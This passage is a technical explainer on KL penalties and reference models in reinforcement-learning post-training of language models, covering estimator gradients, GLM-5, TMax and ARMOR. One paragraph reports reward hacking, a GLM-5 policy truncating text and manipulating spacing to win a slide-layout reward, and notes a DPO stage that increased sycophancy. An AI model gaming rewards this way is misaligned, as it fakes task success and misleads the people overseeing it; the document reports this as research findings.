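For agent tasks, GLM-5 used a simpler version that divides the trainer's current probability by the one the sampler recorded. This single ratio covers both numerical differences and outdated weights, and the developers do not have to store old versions of the model. In TMax, collapse seemed less severe with DPPO than with GRPO, and with 32 rollouts per task than with 8.

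### Drift since the last sample and drift since the start

IcePop and DPPO, like PPO's clipping, compare the policy only with a recent version of itself, whereas a KL penalty with a fixed reference model limits how far the policy drifts in total from the start of training.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001, and each update raises it by 28%, the largest increase that GLM-5's clipping rewards. After 26 updates, its probability is 0.61. No single update has exceeded the limit, but a penalty for moving away from the starting model would now be β × 6.4 each time the policy produced this token.

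A KL penalty also loses its hold on the starting point if developers keep replacing the reference with the current policy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Suppose each round of training reaches the tilted distribution, which then becomes the next reference. After n rounds,

π_n(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(n r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum of a single round with a penalty of β/n. In the four-answer example, ten rounds at β = 1 would give the same result as one round at β = 0.1, where the model almost always answers D.

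According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), Kimi K3's predecessors K1.5 and K2 used a moving reference of this kind. Lambert describes K2 as having no reference policy, which is consistent with the paper only if "reference" means a fixed starting model. The paper's proof that a Kimi-style algorithm can come close to the highest possible reward relies on resetting the reference, because a fixed one would keep the policy from getting that close.

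### Why many KL terms had the wrong gradient

Experience with KL penalties is also harder to interpret than it seems, because many programs did not apply the penalty that their formulas described. They estimate the divergence from sampled answers, usually in one of three ways. With u = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), these are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

For an answer twice as likely under the policy as under the reference, k1, k2 and k3 give 0.69, 0.24 and 0.19. The usual log-ratio (k1) and GRPO's estimate (k3) are both right on average, and k3 is usually less noisy. k2 is an approximation that works well when the two models are close.

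Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why an estimate that is right on average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the value of the estimate for each answer and how often each answer appears. When a developer puts the estimate in the loss, standard software differentiates only the value and treats the sampled answers as fixed. For single draws from the current policy, the results are:

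| | Average gradient when placed in the loss |
|---|---|
| k1 | Zero |
| k2 | The gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), as intended |
| k3 | The gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the opposite order |

In the loss, k1 adds noise to the gradient but does not, on average, pull the policy toward the reference model. The gradient of k2 is log(π/π_ref) × ∇ log π, which is a policy gradient with the log-ratio as a penalty. The average gradient of k3 is −E_{y∼π_ref}[ ∇ log π(y|x) ], the same as the gradient of the SFT loss on answers written by the reference model. GRPO uses k3, so its KL term pulls the policy back roughly as imitating the reference would.

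The order of the divergence changes the optimum. Tang and Munos derive that training with k3 in the loss leads to probabilities of β π_ref/(λ − r), where λ is a constant that makes them sum to one. In the four-answer example, this gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended penalty, β = 1 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| k3 in the loss, β = 1 | 0.234 | 0.264 | 0.132 | 0.370 |
| Intended penalty, β = 0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 |
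| k3 in the loss, β = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.930 |

With k3 at β = 1, the model writes the rare answer D about twice as often as it would under the intended penalty. At β = 0.1, k3 preserves some of the other answers, which the intended penalty almost eliminates.

In language model training, programs usually apply these terms one token at a time. An early token can lead the model into text that the reference model would rarely produce, but a per-token loss does not penalize the early token for what follows, so even k2 gives only part of the correct gradient. The missing part could be large for an agent, because its first commands affect everything it sees later.

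A biased gradient is not always harmful. Shah and colleagues found that training was stable with k3 in the loss, despite its bias, but collapsed with k3 in the reward. Some runs with k1 in the loss became unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, but even this combination does not give the exact gradient when rollouts are outdated.

This makes TMax's trade-off harder to generalise. Its software extends open-instruct, one of the projects that Tang and Munos list as possibly affected. Lambert notes that open-instruct applies the KL term directly in the loss. The small penalty that lowered the reward may therefore differ from the one in the textbook formula.

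### The case for keeping a reference model

Some of the reasons for the original KL penalty remain. Learned reward models can still be exploited, and GLM-5 uses them for general conversation, alongside rule-based rewards and language models that write evaluations. Checkable rewards can also be flawed. When GLM-5's developers rewarded well-laid-out slides, the policy learned to cut off overlong text and manipulate the spacing. Ivison and colleagues later had GPT-5.6 Sol review their training tasks, and its review rated the tests in 76% of them too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the job. A KL penalty could slow the exploitation of such flaws, but both teams removed the cause by fixing the tests.

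Shah and colleagues found that KL regularisation towards a reference model could also stabilise training on very outdated samples, which fits TMax's milder collapses.

GLM-5 itself brings reference models back at the end, to recover skills that later stages had weakened. In this final stage, called on-policy cross-stage distillation, the model writes its own answers to prompts from earlier stages. The saved model from the relevant stage acts as a teacher, and each token has the advantage

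log( π_teacher(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) )

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the current model gives it 0.1, the advantage is +1.39. If the probabilities are reversed, it is −1.39. Averaged over the model's own text, the advantage is −KL(π‖π_teacher). This stage therefore has the same form as training on a KL penalty alone, but with a reference that depends on the prompt. Leaving the penalty out of the earlier stages lets the model learn faster, and this stage then repairs some of the resulting damage.

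Preserving variety may require using the reference model differently. *ARMOR*, a method for mathematical reasoning, adds one correct answer from a reference model to each group of the policy's own answers. The experiments first trained a seven-billion-parameter model until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked, then used that version as the reference. When training continued with a KL penalty, strengths of up to 0.1 only delayed a decline in accuracy, while a strength of 1 prevented the decline but stopped the model from improving. Adding reference answers kept training stable, and adjusting the probability ratios to account for them allowed further gains. But the method skips any prompt for which the reference produces no correct answer, so the policy cannot learn directly from those problems.

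### What limits drift when β is zero

Even without a reference model, the starting weights still matter because each update changes them only slightly. TMax uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and an optimiser that typically moves each weight by no more than about that amount per step. Over 500 steps, a weight would move by roughly 0.0005 at most. This limits changes in behaviour only loosely, since Olmo 3's DPO stage greatly increased sycophancy with a tiny change in the weights.

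On-policy sampling restricts training to answers the model already sometimes writes, and clipping and masking limit how much it learns from any one batch. A short run limits how far these updates accumulate. Ivison and colleagues also tested the model every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on the easier terminal benchmark. This is a form of early stopping, which had much the same effect as a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

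With these limits alone, TMax improved on some tasks outside its training set. Its nine-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME problems. The model could use a terminal in both tests, so the results are weak evidence about abilities further from the training tasks, such as open-ended conversation. If those abilities decline during training, an objective with β = 0 has no term that draws the model back towards its original behaviour.
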